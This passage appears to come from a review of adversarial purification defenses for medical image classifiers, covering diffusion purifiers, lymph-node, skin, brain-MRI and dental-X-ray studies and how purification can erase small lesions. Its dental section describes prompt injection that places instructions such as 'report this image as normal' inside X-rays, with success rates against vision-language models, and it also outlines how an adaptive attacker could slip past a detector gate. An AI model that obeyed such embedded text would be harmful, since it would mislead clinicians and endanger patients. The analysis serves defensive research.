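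### Steering the reconstruction with the input

All the tests of newer purifiers in this section used everyday photographs, pictures of house numbers or faces, and none measured whether a medical finding survives purification. But each method relies on some difference between an attack and the content worth keeping, so one can ask whether a small finding would differ from an attack in the same way.

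The most direct way to keep detail is to use the incoming image as a reference during reconstruction. GDMP, a purifier from 2022, does this by steering the reverse process toward the input. This works only if some strength of steering restores the content without restoring the perturbation. That is plausible for the outline of a truck, which may differ from the background by a hundred grey levels. But a lesion six levels brighter than its surroundings is about as faint as an attack, so steering strong enough to restore the lesion will probably restore much of the attack as well.

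Lee and Kim's attack reduced GDMP's accuracy to 24.1%, about half of DiffPure's 46.8%. An older attack had left GDMP's accuracy at 75.6%. The two purifiers differ in other ways, so GDMP's steering may not explain the whole gap between them.

*NADD* describes a compromise in which the purifier adds more noise than earlier ones, then corrects the output so that its distance from the input stays between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is there because images very close to an attacked input are often misclassified too. This may work well for labels, but these limits, like the one in DiffPure's second theorem, control only the total change to the image, and altering a nine-pixel lesion barely adds to that total.

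### Keeping the coarse structure

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Pei, Ma and colleagues compared clean and attacked photographs and found that attacks generally damage high frequencies more than low ones, in both amplitude and phase.

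At each step of reconstruction, their purifier therefore replaces the low-frequency amplitudes with those of the input. They found that copying even the low-frequency phase would preserve the perturbation, so the purifier instead keeps the phase within a set range of the input's. The diffusion model generates the high frequencies.

The method assumes that the important content is coarse and that a model can safely regenerate the rest. This assumption fits small findings poorly. If the purifier keeps the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction, it retains over nine tenths of the energy (the sum of squared values) of the faint 400-pixel square lesion in the previous section's example, but less than half that of the nine-pixel one. The diffusion model has to supply the rest, including the sharp edge, from its prior and whatever survived the noise.

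*DBLP* uses edges instead. It blurs the image by several different amounts, detects edges in each version and combines them into a map that guides the reconstruction. Blurring first makes the perturbation less likely to appear as an edge. The map helps if the important objects have clear outlines, but a hazy patch in the lung may never cross the detector's threshold, in which case the map won't guide the purifier to preserve it.

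The edge maps also show how little accuracy depends on detail. Removing them lowered accuracy on attacked photographs only slightly, from 75.6% to 74.2%, but raised a standard measure of visible difference from the clean image by more than a third, from 0.101 to 0.139.

### Adding noise where the classifier is most active

Pei, Lyu and colleagues add more noise to the regions of an image where their program measures the strongest internal activity in the classifier. They reason that a perturbation does most of its harm in the regions that influence the classifier most, so the purifier can add less noise elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, the high-activity regions get noise at a $t^*$ of 0.2 and the rest at 0.05.

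For medical images, this would preserve the background better than the finding, which is close to the opposite of what one would want. If a model detects nodules well, its activity should be strongest around the nodule, so the purifier would add the most noise there. On the usual noise schedule, an ideal observer's AUC for the nine-pixel lesion falls from 0.73 at a $t^*$ of 0.05 to 0.56 at 0.2. A lesion that the model barely responds to would get less noise, but the model is also most likely to miss that lesion.

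Pei, Lyu and colleagues also noticed that regenerated regions could match the texture of their surroundings and still have the wrong content. They solved this for photographs by adding noise again and denoising until the region was consistent with its surroundings. In a medical scan, the same process could replace a lesion with what looks like healthy tissue.

### Making the parts of an image predict each other

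AMRM-Pure uses a model that learns to reconstruct hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. To fill in a hidden hole in a roll of tape, for example, the model relies mostly on a similar hole elsewhere in the picture and on the patches nearby. After an attack, it relies on distant patches with different colors and shapes, and the reconstruction gets much worse. Dou and colleagues use that error as a signal. Their purifier looks for a correction $\Delta$ to the incoming image $x_a$ that makes the patches easier to reconstruct:

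$$\min_{\Delta}\; L_{\text{rec}}(x_a + \Delta) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\Delta\|_\infty \le C$$

Here $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error and $C$ is the largest correction allowed at any pixel. Ideally, the purifier would restore the relations between patches in the clean image, but it has no clean image to compare with. Dou and colleagues prove a lower bound on the reconstruction error that rises as those relations change, and they use this bound to justify minimizing the error instead.

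The limit $C$ helps keep the purified image faithful to its input. If the purifier can change each pixel by at most eight levels, it can't erase a bright tumor, whatever prior it uses. It could still erase a lesion that is only six levels brighter than its surroundings.

The method also assumes that each part of a clean image can be predicted from the others. This holds for repeated structures such as ribs, but not for a single small nodule, because nothing in the rest of the lung indicates that it should be there. The nodule raises the reconstruction error just as a perturbation does, and making it fainter would lower the error. A model trained on images with many nodules might handle this better, but only if the visible patches contain some hint of the nodule.

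The version with the best results adds a training stage that rewards correct classification. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack from 50.6% to 62.1%. The added stage trains the purifier to preserve whatever determines the label, so training with labels that depend on small findings might help it preserve those findings.

### Does staying close to the input preserve the attack?

A program can preserve an image's content and still offer little protection against attacks. Chen and Lu tested DDA, which is not a security purifier but a diffusion tool that restores degraded photographs, using the input's low frequencies as a guide. With DDA, accuracy was 77.9% on clean ImageNet photographs, three points below the unprotected classifier, but 1.4% on attacked ones, although the attack did not take DDA into account.

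Protection and preservation don't always conflict. In tests by Pei, Ma and colleagues, the frequency-based purifier gave higher accuracy under attack than DiffPure and outputs more similar to the clean photographs. On attacked images, it scored 0.877 on one similarity measure, compared with 0.820 for DiffPure, and 0.956 on another, compared with 0.949. Both scores come from general image-recognition models, so they measure whether two pictures have similar content and may miss a change of a few pixels.

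A purifier can improve at both protection and preservation when attacks differ from image content in ways it can exploit. They often do in photographs, where an object such as a truck is large, has clear edges and consists of parts that go together. A small, faint or rare finding has fewer of these properties and in several respects is more like the attack's perturbation. Better results on ImageNet are therefore weak evidence that a purifier has become safer for such findings.

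Chen and Lu's purifier, MAEP, appears to avoid the conflict. They trained it to turn attacked images back into clean ones and to fill in hidden patches, without using diffusion. Its outputs for clean ImageNet photographs had a structural similarity of 0.93 to the originals, and its accuracy under attack was 73.9%. But they tested it only against attacks designed without taking the purifier into account. Part of MAEP's training objective comes from DISCO, the purifier that fell to 0% in Lee and Kim's tests, so the 73.9% is weak evidence of how well MAEP would hold up against an attacker who knows about it.

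### What happens to images that nobody attacked

Chen and Lu also measured how much diffusion purifiers change clean ImageNet photographs. DiffPure's outputs had a structural similarity of 0.73 to the originals, and the typical pixel error, converted from their figures, was about 14 grey levels. That is more than three times the largest change an attacker may make to any pixel in the usual ImageNet test. In one photograph of food, the purifier visibly altered a kiwi, a strawberry and some bread. MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input as a guide, had a lower similarity of 0.68 and an error of about 20 levels. So using the input as a guide doesn't guarantee a more faithful image. Chen and Lu argue that researchers often overlook such changes because they tune purifiers for accuracy.

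To study what purifiers do to perturbations, Wang and colleagues added five patterns of random noise to an image, purified each version repeatedly and compared the average outputs with the purified original. At many pixels, the outputs differed from the purified original in the same direction, whether the noise had made the pixel brighter or darker. Fewer pixels returned to their original response, as all would have if the purifier had simply removed the noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that purification usually smooths or redirects a perturbation and rarely reverses it.

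This fits Yuezhang and Wei's finding that purified images end up farther from the clean ones than the attacked images were, but the evidence is indirect because the test used random noise rather than attacks. With diffusion purifiers, some of the pattern could also be due to chance, because all five comparisons use the same purified original. If the outputs varied only through the purifier's own randomness, that original would be the brightest or darkest of the six at a third of the pixels, and all five differences there would have the same sign. Wang and colleagues count only differences of more than two grey levels, which removes some of these cases.

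In a test on a clean photograph, blurring and JPEG compression left the image close to the original, while diffusion purifiers made stronger, structured changes.

The changes can also reduce accuracy when images differ from the purifier's training data. Chen and Lu recolored ImageNet photographs to match the colors of other photographs. Accuracy fell about twice as much with diffusion purifiers as with MAEP. They explain that developers usually train classifiers on recolored and rotated copies, so that such variation doesn't affect the classification, but train diffusion models only on natural-looking images. The purifier then makes an unusual but valid image look more like its training data.

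A purifier can also protect less well when it was trained on a different set of images. On CIFAR-10 images, again under an attack designed without accounting for the purifier, DiffPure's accuracy was 89.5% with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and 69.0% with one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs. If a hospital buys a purifier trained on images from another hospital's scanners, the purifier could alter normal images more and protect less against attacks.

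## Purifying lymph-node slides in cancer detection

Most tests of diffusion purifiers use everyday photographs. Ankile, Midgley and Weisshaar ran an early medical test in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2023). They purified microscope images of lymph nodes and checked whether a classifier could still find cancer in them. The study is small, about the scale of a student project, but it uses images in which the correct answer can depend on a handful of pixels.

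Cancer often spreads first to nearby lymph nodes, so pathologists examine thin, stained slices of them under a microscope. Cancer that has spread to a node is called a metastasis, and it can range from a few cells to a mass that fills the node. A scanned slice is far too large for an ordinary classifier, so programs cut it into small square patches and classify each one.

### A small experiment on tissue patches

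The images came from PatchCamelyon, a public collection of 327,680 patches, each 96 by 96 pixels. Half have metastatic tissue in the center. The classifier was a ResNet, a standard type of image-recognition network.

The purifier works like DiffPure. Ankile and colleagues trained its diffusion model from scratch on about 30,000 tissue patches, which took a couple of hours on a single GPU. They write that the model had ample room for improvement but that they lacked the computing power.

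To choose the purification strength, they purified attacked images at values of $t^*$ from 0.001 to 0.3. Accuracy was similar over a wide range but dropped above 0.2. They chose 0.04 over 0.1 for speed, because it takes 40 denoising steps instead of 100. The lower value is also safer for small findings. On the usual noise schedule, it adds noise with a standard deviation of about 18 grey levels.

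The attacks changed each pixel by at most two grey levels. The table gives the results for 1,000 test images.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 6% |
| Added noise, not removed | 66% | 58% |
| Adversarial training | 70% | 57% |
| Diffusion purifier | close to 87% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the attack made the undefended classifier far worse than chance. The purifier restored most of the classifier's accuracy. The abstract gives the improvement as up to 88% of the original model's accuracy, which readers could easily mistake for a robust accuracy of 88%.

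Ankile and colleagues give no number for the purifier's accuracy on clean images. They only show it as a bar in a chart and describe it as close to the original. The exact figure matters because most real images have not been attacked. The purifier raises accuracy on attacked images by 69 points. If it lowers accuracy on clean images by one point, purifying every image raises overall accuracy only when attackers have altered more than about 1.4% of the images. With a three-point drop, the threshold is about 4.2%.

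Adding noise without removing it cut clean accuracy to 66%. The authors had reasoned that if a noisy image contains enough information for a diffusion model to restore it, the classifier might be able to use that information too. The classifier mostly couldn't, probably because it hadn't been trained on noisy images. Much of the purifier's benefit may therefore come from turning noisy patches back into the kind of image the classifier was trained on. Comparing the purifier with a classifier retrained on noisy patches would have been a harder test.

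The adversarial training result is also a weak benchmark. Six of the seven network designs tested ended up guessing at random, so the figures come from the seventh, a GoogLeNet, rather than the ResNet used elsewhere in the study. *Hierarchical Self-supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average robustness gain of 54.31% with a newer training method, under attacks with full access to the model, and a purifier built today would have to compete with that method.

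### Whether the attacker knew about the purifier

Ankile and colleagues describe their attacks as adaptive and "designed with full knowledge of the model's defense". The formula they print doesn't fit this description:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $\Delta$ the set of allowed perturbations. The loss $\ell$ grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. An attack on the whole system would also include the purifier, $P$:

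$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \ell\big(h_\theta(P(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

Other details suggest that Ankile and colleagues did not use $h_\theta$ loosely to mean the whole system. The adversarial example they print fools the ResNet without a purifier. In the notes to their code, they write that they created many attacks and ran them through their framework at different purification levels, whereas an adaptive attacker would compute a new attack for each level. The attacks therefore probably ignored the purifier. If so, the 75% is the defended system's accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier.

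That leaves its accuracy against a better-informed attacker unknown. In Lee and Kim's adaptive test on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy was about half what it was against an attack that ignored the purifier, but the drop on tissue images could be smaller or larger.

Even if the attacks did ignore the purifier, accuracy with it was still about 12 points lower on attacked patches than on clean ones, compared with a drop of about one point for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The low noise level, the short training or the difficulty of the task could each explain the larger drop.

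### Destroyed details and near-normal accuracy

Ankile and colleagues show one patch in its original, attacked and purified versions. The classifier recognizes metastatic tissue in the original. The attacked patch looks the same, but the classifier gives a 99.97% probability that it contains no metastasis. They circle several places where the purified patch differs from the original and write that purification destroyed some details. They don't identify the structures inside the circles, which could be unimportant texture or cell nuclei that a pathologist would want to see. They also noticed that above a certain noise level, the diffusion model produced an image quite different from its input.

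The high clean accuracy suggests that the purifier usually preserves enough of each image for the classifier to choose the right label. The researchers also take it as a sign that the purified images are faithful to the originals, but a minority of patches could still have lost important detail.

PatchCamelyon's labeling rule makes such losses plausible. A patch is labeled cancerous if its central 32-by-32-pixel region contains at least one pixel of tumor tissue, so a single pixel out of the patch's 9,216 can determine the label. Ankile and colleagues suggest that adversarial training did so badly because a model can't learn to ignore small changes when its task is to detect them. A purifier has a similar problem because it has to remove a faint adversarial pattern while keeping faint signs of cancer.

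The classifier rarely has to rely on a single pixel. A patch with one cancerous pixel in its central region may lie on the border of a large tumor, in which case the tumor is often visible outside that region. A tiny metastasis surrounded by healthy tissue is much harder for the purifier to preserve. PatchCamelyon gives both patches the same label, so readers can't tell from an accuracy figure whether the purifier affects them differently.

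Suppose a balanced test set of 1,000 patches includes 50 with a tiny, isolated metastasis. Those two numbers are invented, but the starting accuracy of 87% comes from the study.

| Patches | Correct before purification | Correct after purification |
|---|---|---|
| 500 healthy | 440 | 445 |
| 450 with a large area of tumor | 405 | 405 |
| 50 with a tiny metastasis | 25 | 10 |
| All 1,000 | 870 (87%) | 860 (86%) |

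Accuracy falls by one point, but the classifier misses 15 of the 25 tiny metastases it used to find. If purification also helped the classifier correctly label ten more healthy patches, accuracy wouldn't fall at all. Sensitivity, the share of cancerous patches that the classifier finds, is a better measure, but it only falls from 86% to 83%. The loss becomes obvious only when researchers report results by metastasis size.

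A test on 1,000 images can easily miss a one-point change anyway. For an accuracy of 87%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{1000}} \approx 0.011$$

or about 1.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 89%. If all we have is two accuracies measured this way, the difference between them is uncertain by about three points in either direction. A measured fall of one point is then compatible with a true fall of almost four points or a gain of almost two.

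Researchers can narrow the confidence interval by testing the same images with and without the purifier and comparing the answers image by image. Suppose purification turns 40 correct answers into wrong ones and 30 wrong answers into correct ones. The net fall is again one point, but the interval now runs from a fall of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.6. Ankile and colleagues report only overall accuracies, which don't allow this comparison.

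Errors on patches also matter more for some patients than for others. A large metastasis covers many patches, so a program that misses a few of them will still flag the slide. A tiny metastasis may occupy only one or two, and if the purifier erases those, the program reports the slide as clear. Real slides also don't have equal numbers of healthy and cancerous patches. If a slide has 20,000 patches and two contain cancer, a program that misses both can still classify 99.99% of the patches correctly.

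### A larger measured loss in skin images

Purifying skin images causes a large, measured loss of accuracy on clean images. *Reversing Skin Cancer Adversarial Examples by Multiscale Diffusive and Denoising Aggregation Mechanism* (Wang, Li and Shen, 2022) presents MDDA, a purifier that doesn't use a generative model. It copies the image at four sizes, adds noise to each copy and removes the noise by evening out differences between neighboring pixels. It then blends each copy with those closest to it in size. It repeats these steps three or five times, depending on the expected strength of the attack, and combines the copies into one image.

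One test of MDDA used ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 magnified skin images in eight diagnostic classes. Six kinds of attack each reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%, five of them while changing each pixel by at most two grey levels. With MDDA, accuracy under these attacks was between 57% and 64%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.0% to 69.1%. For a typical attack of these six, purifying every image would raise overall accuracy only if attackers had altered more than about 17% of the images. The attacker had full access to the classifier but apparently didn't take MDDA into account, so the threshold could be higher against a better-informed attacker.

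The alternatives they tested also had weaknesses. NRP, a purifier based on a trained neural network, lowered clean accuracy to 52.8% with its published settings and reached at most 40% accuracy under attack. A defense that enlarges the image with a super-resolution network kept clean accuracy at 79.1% but reached at most 23% under attack.

Wang, Li and Shen found that more noise improved protection but lowered accuracy on clean images. They chose a noise level that kept this accuracy above 65%, which they consider comparable to doctors' accuracy at telling several skin diseases apart. That standard is questionable for a purifier, because a patient whose cancer the model would have found in the original image is worse off if the model misses it after purification, however well doctors do on average.

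Overall accuracy can also hide the loss of a rare disease. Ordinary moles make up 51% of the collection and squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, only 2.5%. On test images with the same proportions, a model that completely stopped recognizing this cancer would lose at most 2.5 points of accuracy. The authors acknowledge that protection is still weak for some classes, such as actinic keratosis, a lesion that can develop into cancer. But they report results by disease only for attacked images, so it isn't clear which diseases account for the 13-point fall in accuracy on clean ones.

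### Later work in pathology

A defense can restore a model's accuracy while removing detail that a pathologist needs. Wang, Yang and colleagues, whose fixed pattern fooled several pathology models, tried to remove it with a low-pass filter, which blurs fine detail, rather than a generative purifier. The filter largely restored the models' accuracy at recognizing tissue types, but the researchers call the loss of image quality clinically unacceptable.

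They express that loss as a reduction in numerical aperture, which limits how fine a detail a microscope lens can resolve. Their three filters were equivalent to apertures of about 0.123, 0.049 and 0.025. The standard formula for the finest visible detail, the wavelength of light divided by twice the aperture, gives about 2, 6 and 11 micrometers in green light. The nucleus of a small white blood cell is about 7 micrometers across, so the strongest filter would blur away its internal structure and much of its outline. An attacker who accounted for the filter could still defeat the defense.

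Zhe Li and Bernhard Kainz take a more selective approach in *Stain-Aware Wavelet Regularization for Instant Adversarial Purification in Histopathology* (2026). Laboratories usually color tissue with a blue-purple stain that marks cell nuclei and a pink one that marks most of the rest. According to PulseAugur, a website that publishes AI-generated research summaries, their method separates the image into detail of different sizes and adapts its processing to each stain, which improves robustness by more than 10% while preserving image quality. In principle, such a purifier could treat nuclei more carefully than the surrounding tissue.

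Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying medical images with generative adversarial networks*, report that their purifier, AdvPurify-GAN, compares favorably with adversarial training and other purifiers under standard attacks, but such attacks are usually designed without accounting for the purifier. They present it as the first use of adversarial purification in medical image analysis, although the lymph-node and skin studies came earlier.

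Studies of pathology or skin-image purifiers that report sensitivity by lesion size are hard to find, but *ShapePuri* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose purifier, warns that diffusion purifiers often lose details that are critical when classes differ only slightly.

Some developers of other pathology tools design their programs to avoid hallucination. *One-by-One Stainer* describes a program that makes the colors of differently stained slides more alike. The program calculates each output pixel from only the corresponding input pixel, so it can change colors but can't add new texture. A security purifier could hardly work under the same restriction. It has to compare each pixel with its surroundings, because a change of two grey levels in a single pixel looks like normal variation.

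## Cleaning only suspicious images: brain MRI and dental X-rays

A purifier that processes every lymph-node or skin image can damage any of them, even though attackers have probably altered few or none. Gating limits this damage by purifying only the images that a detector flags as suspicious.

If the lymph-node purifier lowers accuracy on clean images by one point, purifying every image improves overall accuracy only when more than 1.4% of images are attacked, as calculated earlier. If only flagged images are purified, and the detector catches every attack but wrongly flags 18% of clean images, the threshold falls to about 0.26%. If the detector catches only half the attacks, the threshold is about 0.52%. Both of these lower thresholds assume that purification harms flagged clean images no more than other clean images, which is doubtful if the detector tends to flag unusual patients.

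### How MedFedPure chooses which scans to purify

*MedFedPure* (Karami, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) combines gating with a diffusion purifier for brain MRI. It is designed for federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of patients' images. Each hospital runs the detector and purifier when it uses the model on a new scan.

The detector is a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. It divides a scan of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16. During training, the program hides three quarters of the squares, and the network predicts them from the rest. It trains only on unattacked scans. Afterwards, the program scores each new scan by how badly the network reconstructs it:

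$$s(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\|x_p - \hat{x}_p\|^2$$

Here $P$ is the number of squares, $x_p$ is the actual content of a square and $\hat{x}_p$ is the network's reconstruction of it. An attacked scan should score higher because it differs from the scans the network learned to reconstruct. AMRM-Pure also uses this error, but to correct images rather than to select them.

The program ranks the brain scans by score and flags the top 18%. The purifier works like DiffPure and uses the same noise schedule, but it adds more noise to scans with higher scores. Karami and colleagues give no formula for converting a score into a purification strength and don't report the strengths they used.

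### What the 87% measures

The system was tested on Br35H, a public collection of 3,000 brain scans labeled by whether they show a tumor. The attack changed each pixel by up to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just under four of 256 grey levels.

| System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| pFedDef | 98.33% | 49.50% |
| MedFedPure | 97.67% | 87.33% |

The abstract describes this as an improvement from 49.50% to 87.33%, but the lower figure belongs to pFedDef, a rival defense that combines federated learning with adversarial training, not to MedFedPure without purification. Karami and colleagues don't report how MedFedPure's own classifier performs on attacked brain scans with the detector and purifier switched off, or what happens if the purifier processes every scan. So it is unclear how much of the gain comes from purification and how much from the classifier.

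The flagging rule adds to the uncertainty. If every scan in a test set is attacked and the program flags the top 18%, the other 82% reach the classifier unpurified. Purification could then correct at most 18% of the answers, but MedFedPure outscores pFedDef by almost 38 points. On CIFAR-10, the program flags only 5% of images, and the gap under the same type of attack is 64 points. Either MedFedPure's classifier resists the attack much better than pFedDef even without purification, or the experiments applied the rule differently, for example with a threshold taken from clean scans. In that case, nobody can tell from the published figures what share of attacks the detector catches.

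The attack also seems to have been computed without the defense. Its formula uses the gradient of the classifier's error (the direction of pixel changes that increases the error fastest) and includes neither the detector nor the purifier. Karami and colleagues leave adaptive attacks, which take the defense into account, for future work. The 87.33% is therefore probably the accuracy against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector or purifier.

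A better-informed attacker could look for a perturbation that fools the classifier and also keeps the score below the threshold $\tau$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad s(x+\delta) \le \tau$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $\ell$ the classifier's error. A scan altered in this way never reaches the purifier. If evading the detector is difficult, the attacker can instead let it flag the scan and compute a perturbation that survives purification. Gating may make a purifier easier to defeat because it gives the attacker two routes. An attacker might even raise the detector's score on purpose, so that the purifier rewrites the scan heavily and erases a tumor.

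### Flagging scans that nobody attacked

Karami and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, but their rule implies one. If a program flags the top 18% of a set of scans and none has been attacked, every flag is a false alarm. At a hospital with 100,000 scans a year, ten of them attacked, the program would flag 18,000, of which at most one in 1,800 would be an attacked scan. Purifying 18,000 scans is still much better than purifying all 100,000.

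In routine use, scans arrive one at a time, so the hospital would have to compare each new score with a threshold based on earlier scans. The false-alarm rate could then drift if, for example, a new scanner produced noisier images. A large share of scans might exceed the threshold, and the purifier would alter them without anyone having decided that it should.

The clean accuracy of 97.67% is also limited evidence that purification preserves accuracy, because most clean scans probably never went through the purifier. If it processed 18% of them, accuracy on that group could be anywhere from 87% to 100%, depending on how many of the system's errors, which affect 2.33% of all clean scans, fell within it. Separate figures for flagged and unflagged clean scans would show the actual accuracy on each group.

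### Whether unusual anatomy gets the strongest rewriting

The anomaly detectors described earlier also use reconstruction error to find disease. Across the 33 studies in *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging*, the AUC for separating abnormal points in the brain from normal ones ranged from about 0.58 to 0.97. Results were typically better for large, compact lesions such as tumors than for small or diffuse ones. A high reconstruction error may therefore mean that the patient has a tumor, but *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis* notes that errors in brain MRI can also reflect normal variation in anatomy.

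Unlike most of those detectors, MedFedPure's also trains on scans with tumors, because Br35H includes them. A common kind of tumor should therefore raise the detector's score less, but a malformation or rare tumor missing from the training data would still be unfamiliar.

By a rough calculation, an unusual structure can add more to the reconstruction error than an attack adds directly. A perturbation of 0.015 per pixel directly adds at most 0.015², or about 0.0002, to the average squared error. If an unfamiliar structure fills four of the 196 squares and the network gets its brightness wrong by a fifth of the full range, it adds 0.2² × 4/196, or about 0.0008, which is more than three times as much. Attacks can also disturb the reconstruction of the whole image, as Dou and colleagues found with photographs, so the detector may still catch them. But a threshold low enough to catch attacks could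 easily flag images from unusual patients too.

A small lesion that fills a quarter of one square adds only about 0.00005 in the same calculation, which is unlikely to trigger a flag. This is an advantage of gating, because purification erases small lesions most easily. The advantage disappears if something else in the scan is unusual. If a patient has a large cavity from earlier brain surgery and a tiny new tumor, the cavity raises the score, which increases the purification strength, and the extra noise hides the tumor.

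False alarms would also be unevenly distributed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clean scans show unusual anatomy, and the detector flags 180 scans, including 30 of those 50. The purifier then rewrites 60% of the unusual scans but only 16% of the others. The overall false-alarm rate of 18% would not show this difference.

Karami and colleagues didn't test rare anatomy. The closest evidence comes from models that answer questions about medical images. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) matched 100 images of rare anatomical variants with 100 typical ones and asked simple questions, such as how many fingers or kidneys an image shows. Across 25 vision-language models, average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. Three medical students scored 91% on typical anatomy and 83% on rare anatomy, so the variants were usually visible.

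Most of the models' wrong answers described normal anatomy. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models answered 96% of the time that there were two. Horseshoe kidney, the best-known form of such fusion, affects about one person in 500. GPT-5 scored highest on rare anatomy, at 44%, though newer models have since replaced it. In the Qwen3-VL family, a model with 235 billion parameters scored 25.9%, barely more than the 25.0% scored by one with 2 billion. When Mayer and colleagues allowed the answer "Unsure", frontier models chose it for only 2.5% of the rare cases.

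Purifiers may behave similarly, but this is an inference. A purifier's prior also comes mostly from typical images, so it may also make rare anatomy look more normal. However, a vision-language model's mistake may arise in the part that produces language, which a purifier doesn't have. A purifier also works directly on the pixels, and at moderate strength it should preserve a structure as large as a kidney. The thin band of tissue that joins the two halves of a horseshoe kidney is at greater risk. The benchmark is a good reason to test purifiers on rare anatomy, but it doesn't measure how often they would alter it.

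In one of the benchmark's results, however, images of rare and typical anatomy were close together in the internal representations that Mayer and colleagues examined, so a detector based on such representations might not flag rare anatomy. But they averaged the representations over the whole image, which can hide a local difference, and MedFedPure's detector compares pixels instead. In another test, they asked models whether anything in an image was atypical. The models flagged most images in both groups and rarely named the relevant variant, which is roughly how a detector with a very high false-alarm rate would behave.

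A hospital could also use the same kind of detector without a purifier. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* describes a program that checks MRI scans before AI tools use them to plan radiotherapy, and flags unusual ones for quality control. A false alarm there takes up staff time but leaves the scan unchanged, whereas a false alarm in MedFedPure can remove part of the image.

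Researchers deliberately use diffusion models to paint synthetic healthy tissue over tumors in brain MRI, according to *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026). This can make other software more reliable, for example when it aligns scans. A purifier isn't meant to remove tumors, but if it altered a scan strongly enough, it could replace one with tissue that looks just as normal.

### Removing text from dental X-rays

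Some attacks, called prompt injection, put words in the image instead of faint noise. A vision-language model can read text in a picture and may treat a sentence such as "report this image as normal" as an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* tested this on several kinds of medical image, using models that are now out of date. The average success rate ranged from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for microscope images of tissue.

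ProvDent, a 2026 defense for dental X-rays, paints over any text it finds in the image. The tests covered four kinds of attack: text burned into the image, text that imitates a clinical annotation, low-contrast text and a patch at the border. ProvDent rewrites only the areas where it finds text, so it isn't a purifier in the narrow sense, but it has the same basic problem because it has to distinguish what belongs in an image from what doesn't.

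It detected text in 85.0% of the attacked X-rays and in 52.6% of the clean ones, or 142 out of 270. As a way to recognize attacks, text detection therefore does poorly. Many of the clean images probably contain harmless text, since X-rays often do:

- A letter L or R marks the patient's side. The two halves of a jaw look much alike, so without the letter a model may place a decayed tooth on the wrong side if someone has flipped the image.
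- Names and dates connect the image to a patient and show which of two X-rays is newer.
- Tooth numbers, measurements and scale bars let a reader locate a finding or judge its size.
- Arrows and notes record what an earlier dentist saw.

The side marker on a chest X-ray can also show whether a patient's organs are mirrored, as they are in about one person in 10,000, or the image is flipped. In their benchmark images, Mayer and colleagues removed markings that could give away the answer, such as a label pointing out an embryo's head. That is sensible for a fair test of perception, but in a clinic it would delete useful information.

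A text detector can also mistake part of the picture for text. If it classifies the bright edge of a filling as a letter, painting over that edge changes how the tooth looks in the X-ray.

A more selective program could delete only text that resembles an instruction. ProvDent computes an instruction score, which averaged 0.53 on attacked X-rays and 0.05 on clean ones, so the wording often differs enough to help. Imitation annotations are harder to judge, because a note such as "No caries" could come from a dentist or an attacker, and the wording doesn't show which. Of the four attacks, this kind had the highest odds of success against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking the file's history may help more than examining its pixels, for instance if the copy in the X-ray machine has no such note.

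### Comparing two readings

When ProvDent flags an image as suspicious, the model analyzes it twice, once with the text painted over and once unedited. If the answers differ, the text (or its removal) has influenced the result, and ProvDent can abstain and pass the case to a person. This safeguard is useful because it compares the edited image with the original instead of replacing the original.

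The comparison ran on about 57% of attacked X-rays and on none of the clean ones. This avoids unnecessary work for staff, but it also means the comparison could not reveal any harm from removing text from a clean image.

Abstention rates on attacked images varied widely between models. ProvDent abstained on 20.9% of them with MedGemma 4B, 4.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.1% with GPT-4o, although the comparison ran about equally often for all four. A low rate can mean that both readings were correct or that both were wrong in the same way, and the rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

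This safeguard can also be used with images. A hospital that uses a system like MedFedPure could run its classifier on both the flagged scan and the purified version. If the classifier detects a tumor only in the original, either an attacker has added signs of a tumor or the purifier has erased a real one, and a radiologist can often tell which by looking at the original. If it detects a tumor only in the purified scan, an attack may have hidden a real tumor or the purifier may have added a false one.

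The extra work could be modest. If the detector flags 18,000 scans a year and purification changes the classifier's answer for 2% of them (an invented figure), radiologists would have to check 360 scans, about one a day. Comparing the answers won't help when the classifier misses a lesion in both the original and purified scans. An attacker who knows about the comparison can also look for a perturbation that produces the same wrong answer before and after purification, though this should be harder than fooling the classifier once.

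### How an F1 score can hide lost findings

ProvDent's developers also checked whether their system and simpler defenses, such as cropping the image, preserved the models' diagnostic performance on clean X-rays. They measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of abnormal images that a model finds with the share of its "abnormal" answers that are right:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

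$TP$ is the number of abnormal images the model classifies as abnormal, $FP$ is the number of normal images it classifies as abnormal, and $FN$ is the number of abnormal images it classifies as normal. The formula doesn't include normal images that the model classifies correctly.
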